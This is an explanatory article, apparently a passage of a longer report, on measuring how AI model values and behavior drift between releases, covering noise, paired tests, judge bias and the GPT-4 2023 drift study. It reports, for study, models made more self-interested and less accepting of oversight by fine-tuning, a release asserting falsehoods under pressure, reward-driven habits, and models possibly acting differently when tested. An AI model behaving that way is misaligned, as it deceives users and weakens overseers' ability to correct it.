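# Measuring how values and behavior change across successive releases of an AI model family

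## What is compared when one model replaces another

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, replace them every few months. The new model usually keeps the old name and takes a higher number, as when Anthropic followed Claude Opus 4.5 with 4.6 and then 4.7. A series of models from one developer under a shared name is a model family, and each version open to the public is a release. A new release often writes better code or makes fewer factual mistakes. It may also refuse different requests, take a warmer or cooler tone, or answer a moral question differently. Drift means any measured change in values or behavior between two versions, whatever its cause. A small research field now tries to measure drift and find its causes.

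*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. OpenAI had not intended this change. The new model may have been trained on more fantasy fiction, been given a hidden instruction to be playful, or picked up the habit from an earlier model. Users may also have simply started asking about goblins. Talk of goblins does little harm, but much the same explanations are possible when a new release answers a suicidal user worse than the old one did.

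### How a release is made

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large collection of text to predict the next fragment. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these fragments, and what the model learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the network. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists the data for its September 2026 models as public internet text, public and private data sets, and synthetic data that other models generated. Any change in this mixture can change the model's behavior, and the synthetic data can also pass on habits from older models.

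Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. The developer shows the model examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and uses a reward signal to score many answers the model produces itself (reinforcement learning). Anthropic uses this stage to train Claude toward the values in its "constitution", a document that sets out how Claude should behave. Behavior changes if the developer changes the target behavior or if the reward signal reinforces unintended behavior.

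OpenAI traced the goblin mentions to this second kind of problem. ChatGPT offered an optional "Nerdy" personality at the time, and OpenAI had trained its models with a reward that encouraged the style. In 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI audited, that reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of the creatures increased at nearly the same relative rate in answers without those instructions. OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the reward, so the evidence is circumstantial, though the pattern would be hard to explain otherwise.

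A snapshot is a dated version of a model whose weights are fixed. An alias is a name that the developer can point at a different version without notice. For example, the alias gpt-5-chat-latest points to whichever snapshot ChatGPT currently uses. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested this alias in October 2025 with a simulated user who drifts toward delusions and conspiracy theories. They compared their results with those from an August run of the benchmark SpiralBench on the same alias. In August, harmful behaviors such as flattery and feeding delusions outweighed helpful ones about ten to one, and by October the balance had reversed. Differences between the two test runs may account for part of the reversal. But GPT-4o scored about the same in both runs, and such differences would probably have changed its score too.

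Between the weights and the user stands the serving stack, meaning everything else that can alter an answer. It has several parts, and a change can enter at each:

- **System prompt.** These are instructions that the model receives before the user's message. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that it had largely dealt with some weaknesses by updating the prompt on claude.ai, and left the repair in training to future releases.
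- **Router.** This component decides which model answers. Fable 5 falls back to the older Opus 4.8 for high-risk queries, as ITPro reported in *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*, so a test of risky requests may partly test the older model.
- **Content filter.** Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter and went on refining it, as it explained in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*. A newer filter flags harmless coding requests more often, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*.
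- **Settings.** These include how long the model reasons before it answers and how much randomness enters its choice of words.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, which shows how much the rest of the stack can matter. Behavior can also change under a fixed model name. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same moral dilemmas in June and August 2026, using an identifier that Anthropic documents as fixed. The effect of option order roughly halved, while the gap between asking whether the model approves and asking whether it opposes stayed at −0.273. The model also began refusing two veterinary dilemmas. Anthropic's documentation allows for "minor differences" from the serving layer, but Huang could not determine which part of the stack had changed.

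### Why two releases are not controlled variants

Developers have no reason to change only one thing between releases, as a controlled experiment would. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed four families of openly downloadable models through three generations each. Google's Gemma grew from 7 to 9 to 12 billion weights, and its tokenizer or chat format changed at both steps. Five of the study's eight steps kept the size constant but still combined changes in data, architecture, text format and tuning. Fan and colleagues therefore claim only that a score does not carry over to the next generation, without attributing the difference to a particular change.

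Outsiders know even less about closed models, and developers themselves cannot always explain why releases differ. According to Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, each Claude model reflects a slightly different approach to character training, along with many other tuning decisions. The company found measurable differences between releases, including a shift toward caution from Opus 4.6 to 4.7, but wrote that it does not yet understand why such shifts happen.

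### What researchers measure

Studies of drift compare five things. Stated values are what a model says it values or prefers when asked directly. Refusal patterns are the requests it declines, including legitimate ones. Persona traits are lasting features of its manner in ordinary conversation, such as warmth, humor or a readiness to contradict. Expressed values are those its answers reflect when nobody has asked about them, and researchers also look for these in ordinary conversation. Answers to fixed probes are its responses to questions or tasks that are the same for every version. The categories overlap, since a probe can be a question about values or a request that the model may refuse.

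A new release can change on one measure and not on another, or improve on one and worsen on another. When asked about its constitution, Mythos 5.1 endorsed it slightly more than Mythos 5 did, so its stated values moved slightly closer to the developer's target. It also did better on Anthropic's overall audit of misaligned behavior. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often followed system prompts that asked it to assert low-harm falsehoods. On factual questions without access to sources, the change in its net score was within the margin of error. Someone who ran only one of these tests could have reported that the model improved, worsened or stayed the same, depending on the test.

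An average score can hide changes in individual dimensions of behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes models trained on harmful advice. In a preliminary run across seven dimensions, the overall score did not change, but self-interest and acceptance of human oversight clearly did.

### Four explanations and one sum

A change found by a test may be an inherited error, which is a fault that the new model took over from an earlier one through data, grades or supervision that the earlier one supplied. It may be deliberate retargeting, which is a change that the developer wanted. It may be a side effect, which is a real but unintended change caused by something new in training and not passed on by an earlier model. Or it may be a measurement artifact, which is an apparent change that comes from the test, the judge, the settings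 or chance.

GPT-5.1's mentions of goblins look like a side effect of the Nerdy reward. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but its count of goblin mentions rose again, and OpenAI found many examples containing the creatures in the model's fine-tuning data. The company describes a loop in which a model's outputs become training material. If earlier models wrote those examples, which seems likely, GPT-5.5 at least partly inherited the habit from them.

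*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), an experiment on agents that adapt to an evaluator, provides a possible example of a measurement artifact. With a dated version of GPT-4o as the evaluator, the coupling score averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026. In June, the same protocol gave exactly zero in all eight runs. The paper attributes the change to a silent update to GPT-4o. That may be right, but a software fault could also have produced the zeros. Either way, a researcher who tested an old model with the May setup and a new one with the June setup would have found a large difference that had nothing to do with the models.

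A simple sum keeps the possibilities apart:

> observed change = change in the model + change in the serving stack + change in the test or judge + sampling noise

Sampling noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and statistical tests can estimate its size. Estimating the other terms requires holding conditions constant. Huang had two sets of answers from Sonnet 4.6, one collected through a command-line program that adds its own text to each question and one collected without it. They differed by −0.057 on the measure of option order. Based on a later repeat through the same program, the passage of time accounted for −0.091. That left +0.034 that the added text might explain, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

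The terms are not fully independent, because the same stack can affect two models differently. In Huang's comparison, the share of answers in a readable format differed between the two routes by about 41 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 0.1 points for Sonnet 4.6. The dates also differed, so the added text may not explain the whole difference. Still, the same system prompt may not have the same effect on an old model and a new one.

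Whether a change in the stack counts as real depends on the question. A stricter filter makes the product stricter for users, but researchers would be wrong to treat the extra refusals it causes as evidence about the model's values.

If a team keeps the stack and the test constant and asks enough questions to make the noise small, the remaining difference is the first term, a change in the model. Three of the four explanations could account for that change: inherited error, deliberate retargeting and side effect. These can look identical from outside. A goblin in an answer reads the same whether the model copied it from an older model's answers, a careless reward encouraged it, or a developer ordered it. Telling these causes apart takes other evidence, such as training records, a developer's statement of intent, or a second training run without the suspected ingredient.

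The problem gets harder when an earlier model helps to train, grade or audit its successor. Anthropic's models learn partly from text that other models generated, and in its study of expressed values Anthropic had Claude label the values in Claude's own answers. Kaplan argues that a judge need not be perfect, since constant blind spots cancel when a researcher subtracts one version's score from the other's, unless the change falls entirely inside them. But subtraction also cancels faults that both models share. If an older model praises weak business plans in 30 conversations out of 100 and trains its successor to do so equally often, the difference is zero, however good the judge. If the successor does it in 45 conversations, a good judge will detect the increase, but the older model, acting as judge, may classify the praise as kindness and score both versions alike. Detecting either fault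 requires a standard from outside the model family, such as human graders or independently checked answers.

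## How large a difference must be to count as a change

Suppose a new release gives the aligned answer, the one researchers count as well behaved, six percentage points more often than the old release. The model may have changed, or its answers may vary from one test to the next. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, notes that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Before researchers can call a difference drift, they need to know how much their results vary when they repeat the same test on the same model.

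### Where the noise comes from

Some noise comes from randomness in a model's choice of words. Answers vary even when temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, is zero. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent the same prompts repeatedly to two models at temperature zero. The number of different answers averaged 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Both models are small and old. Nicholson also counted any change of wording as a different answer, so these figures exaggerate changes of substance.

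The choice of questions adds more noise. A 200-question test of honesty is a sample from the thousands of questions its designers could have written, and another 200 would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, combines both sources in one formula:

> variance of the average score = (variance between questions + variance within a question ÷ K) ÷ n

Here n is the number of questions and K is the number of times the model answers each one. Repeating questions shrinks only the part due to random answers, while adding questions shrinks both parts. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. A lower temperature changes the behavior under study and can turn variation within questions into variation between them, which repetition cannot reduce.

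Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated how much noise came from randomness in models' answers and how much from the choice of questions, using many pairs of models on tests of skills such as mathematics and programming. When both models in a pair answered the same questions, randomness in their answers usually contributed more noise, so it was often worth asking each question several times.

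Rewording a prompt can also change the answer. When Nicholson rephrased the prompts, still at temperature zero, the share of different answers rose from 24% to 57% for GPT-4o mini and from 9% to 27% for Llama.

Most studies also rely on an AI judge, a language model that labels the answers. The judge may label the same answer differently on a second reading, which adds random noise. It may also make the same mistake every time, which repeating the labeling will not reveal.

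### Comparing a model with itself

The most direct way to measure noise is a null test. Researchers run the same model twice and compare the results as if they came from two releases. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise.

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, studied AI models as reviewers of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 both reviewed 22 of the papers. Fifteen papers moved from the accept side under Opus 4.6 to the reject side under Opus 5.5, and none moved the other way. When Guo ran each version a second time, only one paper per version changed sides. A difference between versions that is so much larger than the difference between reruns hardly needs a statistical test, but smaller differences do.

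A null test measures only the noise from conditions that differ between its two runs. Kaplan found that readings of one unchanged model differed by up to about three points between server instances. A null test with both runs on a single server would miss that noise.

Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of mistaking noise for a change in a single test. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found that repeating such a test every time a new score arrived raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often a team checks.

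### One set of answers, two verdicts

Suppose researchers ask an old and a new version of a model the same 200 yes/no questions, once each. The old version gives the aligned answer to 120 (60%) and the new version to 132 (66%).

| | New version aligned | New version not aligned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version aligned | 112 | 8 | 120 |
| Old version not aligned | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

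Someone who knows only the two percentages has to treat them as independent samples. The standard error, roughly the typical size of a chance difference, is then:

> √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200 + 0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 points

The six-point rise is about 1.25 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five, so the rise is not clear evidence of a change.

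A paired comparison uses the answers question by question. The two versions agree on 172 questions. On the other 28, the new version moved toward the aligned answer 20 times and away from it 8 times. If the overall rate had not changed, a move in either direction would be equally likely, as with a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

> (20 − 8)² ÷ (20 + 8) = 144 ÷ 28 ≈ 5.14

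A value this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. A common correction for small counts subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, which gives 121 ÷ 28 ≈ 4.32 and a probability of about 4%. Both probabilities are below the 5% threshold.

The conclusions differ because the first formula allows for one version getting easier questions by chance, whereas here both versions got the same questions. If their answers had been unrelated, about 53 questions would have changed in one direction and 41 in the other. McNemar's statistic would then have been about 1.5 (z ≈ 1.24), nearly the same as the unpaired result. Pairing helps because the versions agree on most questions, which cuts the standard error here from 4.8 points to 2.6.

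The estimate of the rise is still imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 11 points. Some of the 28 differing answers may not reflect a change between versions, since the old version would probably have switched some answers if asked twice. The evidence for drift is that 20 answers changed in one direction and only 8 in the other.

McNemar's test also assumes that the 200 questions are independent. If the researchers had written 40 questions in five wordings each, answers to the same question would tend to change together, and the 200 answers would contain less information than 200 independent ones. Researchers can correct for this by treating all paraphrases of a question as one unit, for example by resampling whole groups of paraphrases when calculating the interval. In Kaplan's data, correlation among paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. Even doubling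 the variance in the example above would lower z from 2.3 to 1.6, and the change would no longer be significant.

### When a test finds nothing

A test that finds no change may have been too small to detect one. The minimum detectable drift is the smallest true change that a test would detect 80% of the time, and it equals 2.8 standard errors. In the example, it is about 7 points with pairing and 13 or 14 without. Changes in rare behavior take especially large samples to detect. Kaplan calculates that telling a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

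When a test finds no significant change, an equivalence bound shows how large a change could still have gone undetected. The bound is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% confidence interval. In one of Kaplan's comparisons, the measured drift was −1.2 points, with an interval from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound was 2.9 points. In another, the drift was −4.7 points, with an interval from −9.2 to +0.3, so the bound was 9.2 points. Kaplan counted both as null results, but only the first gives much reason to think that the model stayed the same.

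### Testing the method on known changes

Kaplan altered two small open models to check whether these methods would detect the changes. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not. One set of questions tested self-interest by checking whether the model declines resources, access or influence beyond what its task needs. Another tested whether the model accepts its operator stopping or modifying it. Each set had 30 questions, each phrased six ways, for a total of 180 probes. A further 35 questions, each phrased only one way, asked for clearly harmful help. Llama 3.3 70B acted as the judge and sorted the answers into categories.

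To create changes of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions with answers. A share of the answers, called the dose, was subtly harmful, and the rest were correct. The baseline was the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful answers from that of fine-tuning itself.

Kaplan ran the null test on 40 configurations. On self-interest, two runs of the same configuration typically differed by about three points, and the signed differences averaged 0.6 points. The 95% intervals on self-interest wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. This happened once for acceptance of oversight and never for harmful requests.

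The smallest shift the test could detect depended on the model. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest probes and varied so little that 30 stems were enough to detect a shift of about 3 points. For Qwen with reasoning off, and for Llama, the smallest detectable shift was about 6.5 to 11 points. For the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points.

The judge caused little of the noise. When it relabeled 600 replies, it gave 98.5% of them the same label as before. In the self-interest comparisons, it accounted for 2 to 16% of the variability, while the models' own randomness accounted for 73 to 96%. Asking more questions would therefore have improved precision far more than using a more consistent judge.

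The table shows the percentage-point change from the baseline in aligned answers on self-interest. Kaplan did not train Llama on the 25% or 50% doses.

| Share of harmful advice | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

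With reasoning off, Qwen's behavior shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice in its training answers grew, but the same weights showed no detectable shift with reasoning on until that share reached 90%. The medical answers followed the same pattern. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, Qwen gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions with reasoning off and to 2% with it on. Kaplan also measured the model's internal activity along a direction associated with power-seeking. At the 75% share, this activity had moved 71% of the way to its value at a 100% share, the same percentage as self-interested behavior with reasoning off.

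### Why reasoning hid the shift

A small amount of reasoning was enough to remove most of the shift. In a separate run at the 75% dose, Kaplan found a shift of 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points when the model was limited to 256 tokens (text fragments) of reasoning, which usually cut it off before it had finished. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with filler, either rows of dots or one repeated sentence, the shift was about 15 points, compared with 23 points with neither reasoning nor filler. The filler may have reduced the shift somewhat, but the evidence is weak because only one of four such comparisons clearly differed from no reasoning.

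Only under 2% of the replies that Kaplan checked had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer, so the model did not seem to be hiding misaligned plans. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also allow the original safety training to take effect again.

A ceiling effect explains part of the result, because reasoning brought even the baseline model close to 100% aligned, leaving little room for differences to show. The ceiling effect cannot explain the whole result, because Kaplan's percentages imply that at the 75% dose the odds of an aligned answer fell by more than four-fifths with reasoning off, but only by about a quarter with it on.

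In comparisons of real releases, the reasoning setting can create or hide apparent drift. If a developer shortens the default reasoning in a new release, users may see behavior that seems new but that the old model could already produce. Researchers should test both versions with reasoning on and off wherever the developer allows it.

It is unknown whether reasoning hides drift as well in large commercial models. Kaplan used models with only 8 and 9 billion weights, did a single training run for most doses, and induced the drift on purpose. The questions also looked like tests, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

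A real release also comes without a matched baseline. Even fine-tuning on correct advice cut refusals of harmful requests by 19 points in Llama and by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off, although these comparisons were not planned. Anyone who compared only the original model with the version fine-tuned on harmful advice would have blamed that advice for the whole drop in refusals.

### Do a judge's biases cancel?

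Kaplan's argument that a judge's constant biases cancel is only partly true, even when the judge's error rates are the same for both versions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that recognizes 90% of good answers and wrongly passes 30% of bad ones. By the standard formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also sets out, such a judge reports:

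> judged share = 0.90 × true share + 0.30 × (1 − true share)

If the true share stays the same, so does the judged share, but if the true share rises from 60% to 66%, the judged share rises only from 66% to 69.6%, or 3.6 points instead of six. In general, the judged difference equals the real difference multiplied by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, here 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6. Kaplan's classifier of medical advice caught only 77% of known harmful answers. If that rate held for the fine-tuned models, the 54% of answers it labeled harmful at full dose, with reasoning off, would imply a true figure near 70%.

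The judge's error rates may also differ between versions. Kaplan cites the null test as direct evidence that biases cancel, but that test compares a model with itself, so the error rates match automatically. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Two releases from one family may resemble each other more than these models do, but a release that hedges more or writes longer answers could still change how often the judge errs.

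A scorer with high overall accuracy can still mismeasure the difference between two conditions. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) compared how often models made unsupported claims after two different prompts. The difference was 9.3 points when measured with an automatic scorer that had done well in an overall check. It was 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero, when a separate AI rater scored the same answers. Crayton had no human labels to settle which was right, but recommends checking a scorer on the exact comparison a study will report.

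If a team replaces the judge between releases, there is no reason to expect the judges' errors to cancel. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had three open models and their direct successors grade the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, which a fixed adjustment could mostly correct. Mistral Small 3.2 still wrote specific comments on each proposal but gave 93% of them the same score, and no adjustment to the scores can recover the distinctions among those proposals. The two Claude versions in Guo's study disagreed even more. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share on the accept side was 52 percentage points lower with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6.

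The simplest protection against a change in the judge is to keep the old answers and have one judge grade them again alongside the new ones. A team that monitors a product continuously can have the current judge regularly re-grade a fixed set of answers with human labels. Because the answers stay the same, any shift in their scores beyond chance must come from the judge. Li used this method to detect a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 test runs, and never mistook the switch for a change in the product.

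Keeping the same judge does not help if a new release's additional harmful answers all resemble the 23% that Kaplan's medical classifier missed.

Judges also tend to favor answers like their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model that reads both images and text, tended to favor its own successors. An old release judging its successor may therefore favor it or mark it down for sounding different. A judge from another developer reduces the risk but may not remove it, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favor models that function similarly to them.

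This problem could also affect Kaplan's study. The paper says its judge, Llama 3.3 70B, comes from a different family than both tested models, but the judge shares a developer and a name with one of them, Llama 3.1 8B. A second judge, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, also found large shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, so favoritism probably does not explain them. Human checking was limited, though. In the main check of the judge's labels, Kaplan personally labeled 20 of the 60 replies, and an AI assistant labeled all 60.

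## Fixed questions put to successive releases

A simple way to look for drift is to ask an old and a new release the same questions and count the answers that change. If each answer is a yes or no, a number or a letter, a short program can score it, which avoids the errors of AI judges. But poorly chosen questions or a program that misreads the answers can create an apparent change or hide a real one, and both problems affected the best-known study of this kind.

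### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task, including two sets of mathematics problems. All tests used the default system prompt and a temperature of 0.1. The table gives the percentage of questions each snapshot got right or, for sensitive and opinion questions, the percentage it answered at all.

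| Task (number of questions) | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite (1,000) | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Counting "happy" numbers (500) | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Sensitive questions (100) | 21.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Opinion questions (1,506) | 97.6 | 22.1 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Questions needing several facts (7,405) | 1.2 | 37.8 | 22.8 | 14.0 |
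| Code that ran as submitted (50) | 52.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| Medical licensing exam (340) | 86.6 | 82.1 | 54.3 | 54.7 |
| Visual puzzles (467) | 24.6 | 27.2 | 10.9 | 14.3 |

In the first five rows, the two models changed in opposite directions, although both came from the same company and were compared over the same three months. On the medical exam, GPT-4's score fell by only 4.5 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so some June answers corrected earlier mistakes while others introduced new ones.

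### Why the prime-number result changed

The first version of the paper, from July 2023, reported a much larger drop in GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers. According to VentureBeat, Zaharia announced that the model's success rate had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy."

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 test numbers were prime. A model that called every number prime would have scored 100%, and one that called every number composite would have scored zero. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that neither version could really test whether a number was prime, and that the update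 had mainly changed which answer the model guessed.

The revised paper, from October 2023, added 500 composite numbers. Its breakdown of right and wrong answers shows how the old and new figures fit together:

| GPT-4's correct answers | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| 500 prime numbers | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composite numbers | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The first row shows the original headline figures. The revised figures are the averages of the two rows above them, and the June average is close to the 50% that a model would score by always answering "composite".

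Even the revised fall depends on which composite numbers the test contains. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. About two thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5, which makes them easy to recognize. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30. The March GPT-4 got 70% of the random composites right but almost always failed on the harder ones. Both snapshots would have scored about 50% on a mix of primes and these harder composites. The measured fall can therefore be 95 points, 33 points or almost nothing, depending on the numbers tested.

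In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed three hard problems in evaluating language models: sensitivity to the prompt, contamination (test questions already in the training data) and construct validity (whether a test measures what it is supposed to). The prime-number test had poor construct validity, because a change in the model's default guess looked like a loss of mathematical skill.

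GPT-4 had still changed in one important way. In June it no longer followed the prompt's instruction to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Asking for steps had raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made almost no difference in June. Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the test and also found the steps missing.

The "happy" number task gives better evidence that this mattered. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. The model had to count the happy numbers in a short range, so a bias toward answering "prime" or "composite" could not affect the score. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, while its average answer shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10. In June it answered "1" most of the time.

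To interpret such results, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which are what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its behavior, which is what it does with a particular prompt. Models acquire most of their capabilities in pretraining, which developers rarely repeat, while fine-tuning can change behavior every few months. Narayanan and Kapoor found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capabilities, but they accepted that this distinction is little help to someone whose prompt suddenly stops working. The tests also cannot show whether OpenAI intended the shorter answers or whether they were a side effect.

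### When the scoring program misreads the answer

The decline in programming performance shrank and then reversed on further analysis. Chen and colleagues submitted GPT-4's answers directly to LeetCode, a site that runs code against tests. The share that passed fell from 52% to 10% in the June version, which had started to wrap its code in formatting marks that made the submissions invalid. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this test counted an attempt to be helpful as a failure and did not check whether the code was correct.

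The revised paper also reports results with the extra text removed. GPT-4's score then rises from 52% to 70% between versions, and GPT-3.5's from 46% to 48%. GPT-4's rise is uncertain too, because the test had only 50 problems and the scores represent 26 and 35 correct answers. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, the gap would be about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The clearest change is that the June version ignored an instruction to write only code, which is a problem for anyone whose software runs the output directly but does not show that the code itself got worse.

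Formatting had the opposite effect on the questions that needed several facts. GPT-4 answered these through an agent, a program that let it search Wikipedia but accepted replies only in a fixed format. In one example from March, GPT-4 correctly identified two politicians as Democrats, but the agent could not read the reply and returned an error. At least part of the rise from 1.2% to 37.8% therefore came from better formatting, not better knowledge. Evaluators can catch such problems by reporting how many answers the program failed to read and rescoring the answers after cleaning them.

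### Changed opinions and missing opinions

The opinion questions came from public polls. One asked whether the United States would become more or less important in the world over the next 30 years. GPT-3.5 answered nearly all the questions in both March and June, and 27% of its answers changed. To check how much of this was randomness, Chen and colleagues compared two runs of each version. The runs disagreed on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so randomness explains only a small part of the change. The 27% includes changes in every direction, so it does not show that GPT-3.5 moved toward any particular political position.

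GPT-4's response rate fell from 97.6% in March to about 22% in June. In March, its answer to one question was that the United States would become less important. In June, its answer was that the question was subjective and that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions. Its opinions could be compared only on the roughly 330 of 1,506 questions that the June version still answered. A difference on this small group could come from the selection of questions, even if every opinion had stayed the same.

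### Twelve open models and five benchmarks

Chen and colleagues studied one update to each of two closed models. Fan and colleagues audited more releases, three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, using 200 fixed questions from each of five benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias and stereotypes, ToxiGen tests whether it recognizes toxic statements, and XSTest tests for over-refusal. Each question appeared in three templates: a plain version, one with a role and explicit instructions, and one that invited the model to reason. The audit produced about 36,000 answers.

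A family's score on a benchmark changed by an average of 8.00 points from one generation to the next, ignoring direction. Of the 40 changes, 19 (47.5%) were declines. TruthfulQA scores fell by an average of 3.1 points per generation, mostly because of Qwen and Gemma. The overall average change, again ignoring direction, stayed between 6.4 and 9.4 points when any one family or benchmark was left out.

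Fan and colleagues compared the 8.00 points with a simulation in which nothing changed between generations. For each family, benchmark and template, they pooled the three generations' results into a single success rate. They then drew random scores for three simulated generations that all had this rate, 5,000 times. The average simulated difference between neighboring generations was 2.22 points.

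A short calculation gives nearly the same number. Three templates with 200 questions each make 600 answers per score. If p is the probability of a correct answer, then:

> standard error of one score = √(p(1 − p) ÷ 600)
>
> standard error of the difference between two scores = √(2 × p(1 − p) ÷ 600)

In the audit's scores, p(1 − p) averages about 0.236, so the second formula gives a standard error of 0.028, or 2.8 points. The average size of a random difference, ignoring its sign, is about 0.80 times its standard error, or 2.2 points.

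The calculation treats the 600 answers as independent, but they come from only 200 questions. If a model always gave the same answer to a question in all three templates, the effective number would be 200 and the reference would rise to about 3.9 points, still less than half the observed change of 8.00. Using the same questions for every generation lowers the reference, as in a paired comparison. Fan and colleagues saved only the total scores, so they could not calculate the exact noise or run a paired test. They therefore present the gap between the 8.00-point change and the original 2.22-point reference as a large effect, without claiming statistical significance.

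The typical change also differed greatly between families. Averaging the published scores gives 11.3 points for Qwen, 8.6 for Yi, 8.3 for Gemma and 3.7 for Mistral. Mistral's figure is close enough to the higher reference that chance might explain most of it. Some changes in the other families were far too large to be explained by chance. Gemma's BBQ score rose from 30.3% to 65.0% between its second and third generations, and Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell from 51.3% to 24.7%.

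Model size does not seem to be the main reason for the drift. The average change was 8.54 points where the size changed and 7.68 where it stayed the same. The test itself might account for some of the drift. Four of the five benchmarks were nonstandard versions. The XSTest version, for example, used a yes/no question about refusing and labels from simple rules. The audit also limited every answer to 64 tokens, even in the template that invited reasoning, where the program took the last option letter it found. A newer model that explains more could run out of space before reaching its answer and appear to get worse. The program could read 98.6% of answers on average, but a readable letter in an unfinished answer may not be the model's final choice.

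All 12 models had at most 12 billion weights, so the 8-point figure may not apply to large commercial models.

### Moral dilemmas in several formats

Questions about morality have no agreed right answers, so researchers usually compare which considerations a model favors. Many use moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped develop. It explains moral judgments through six concerns: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

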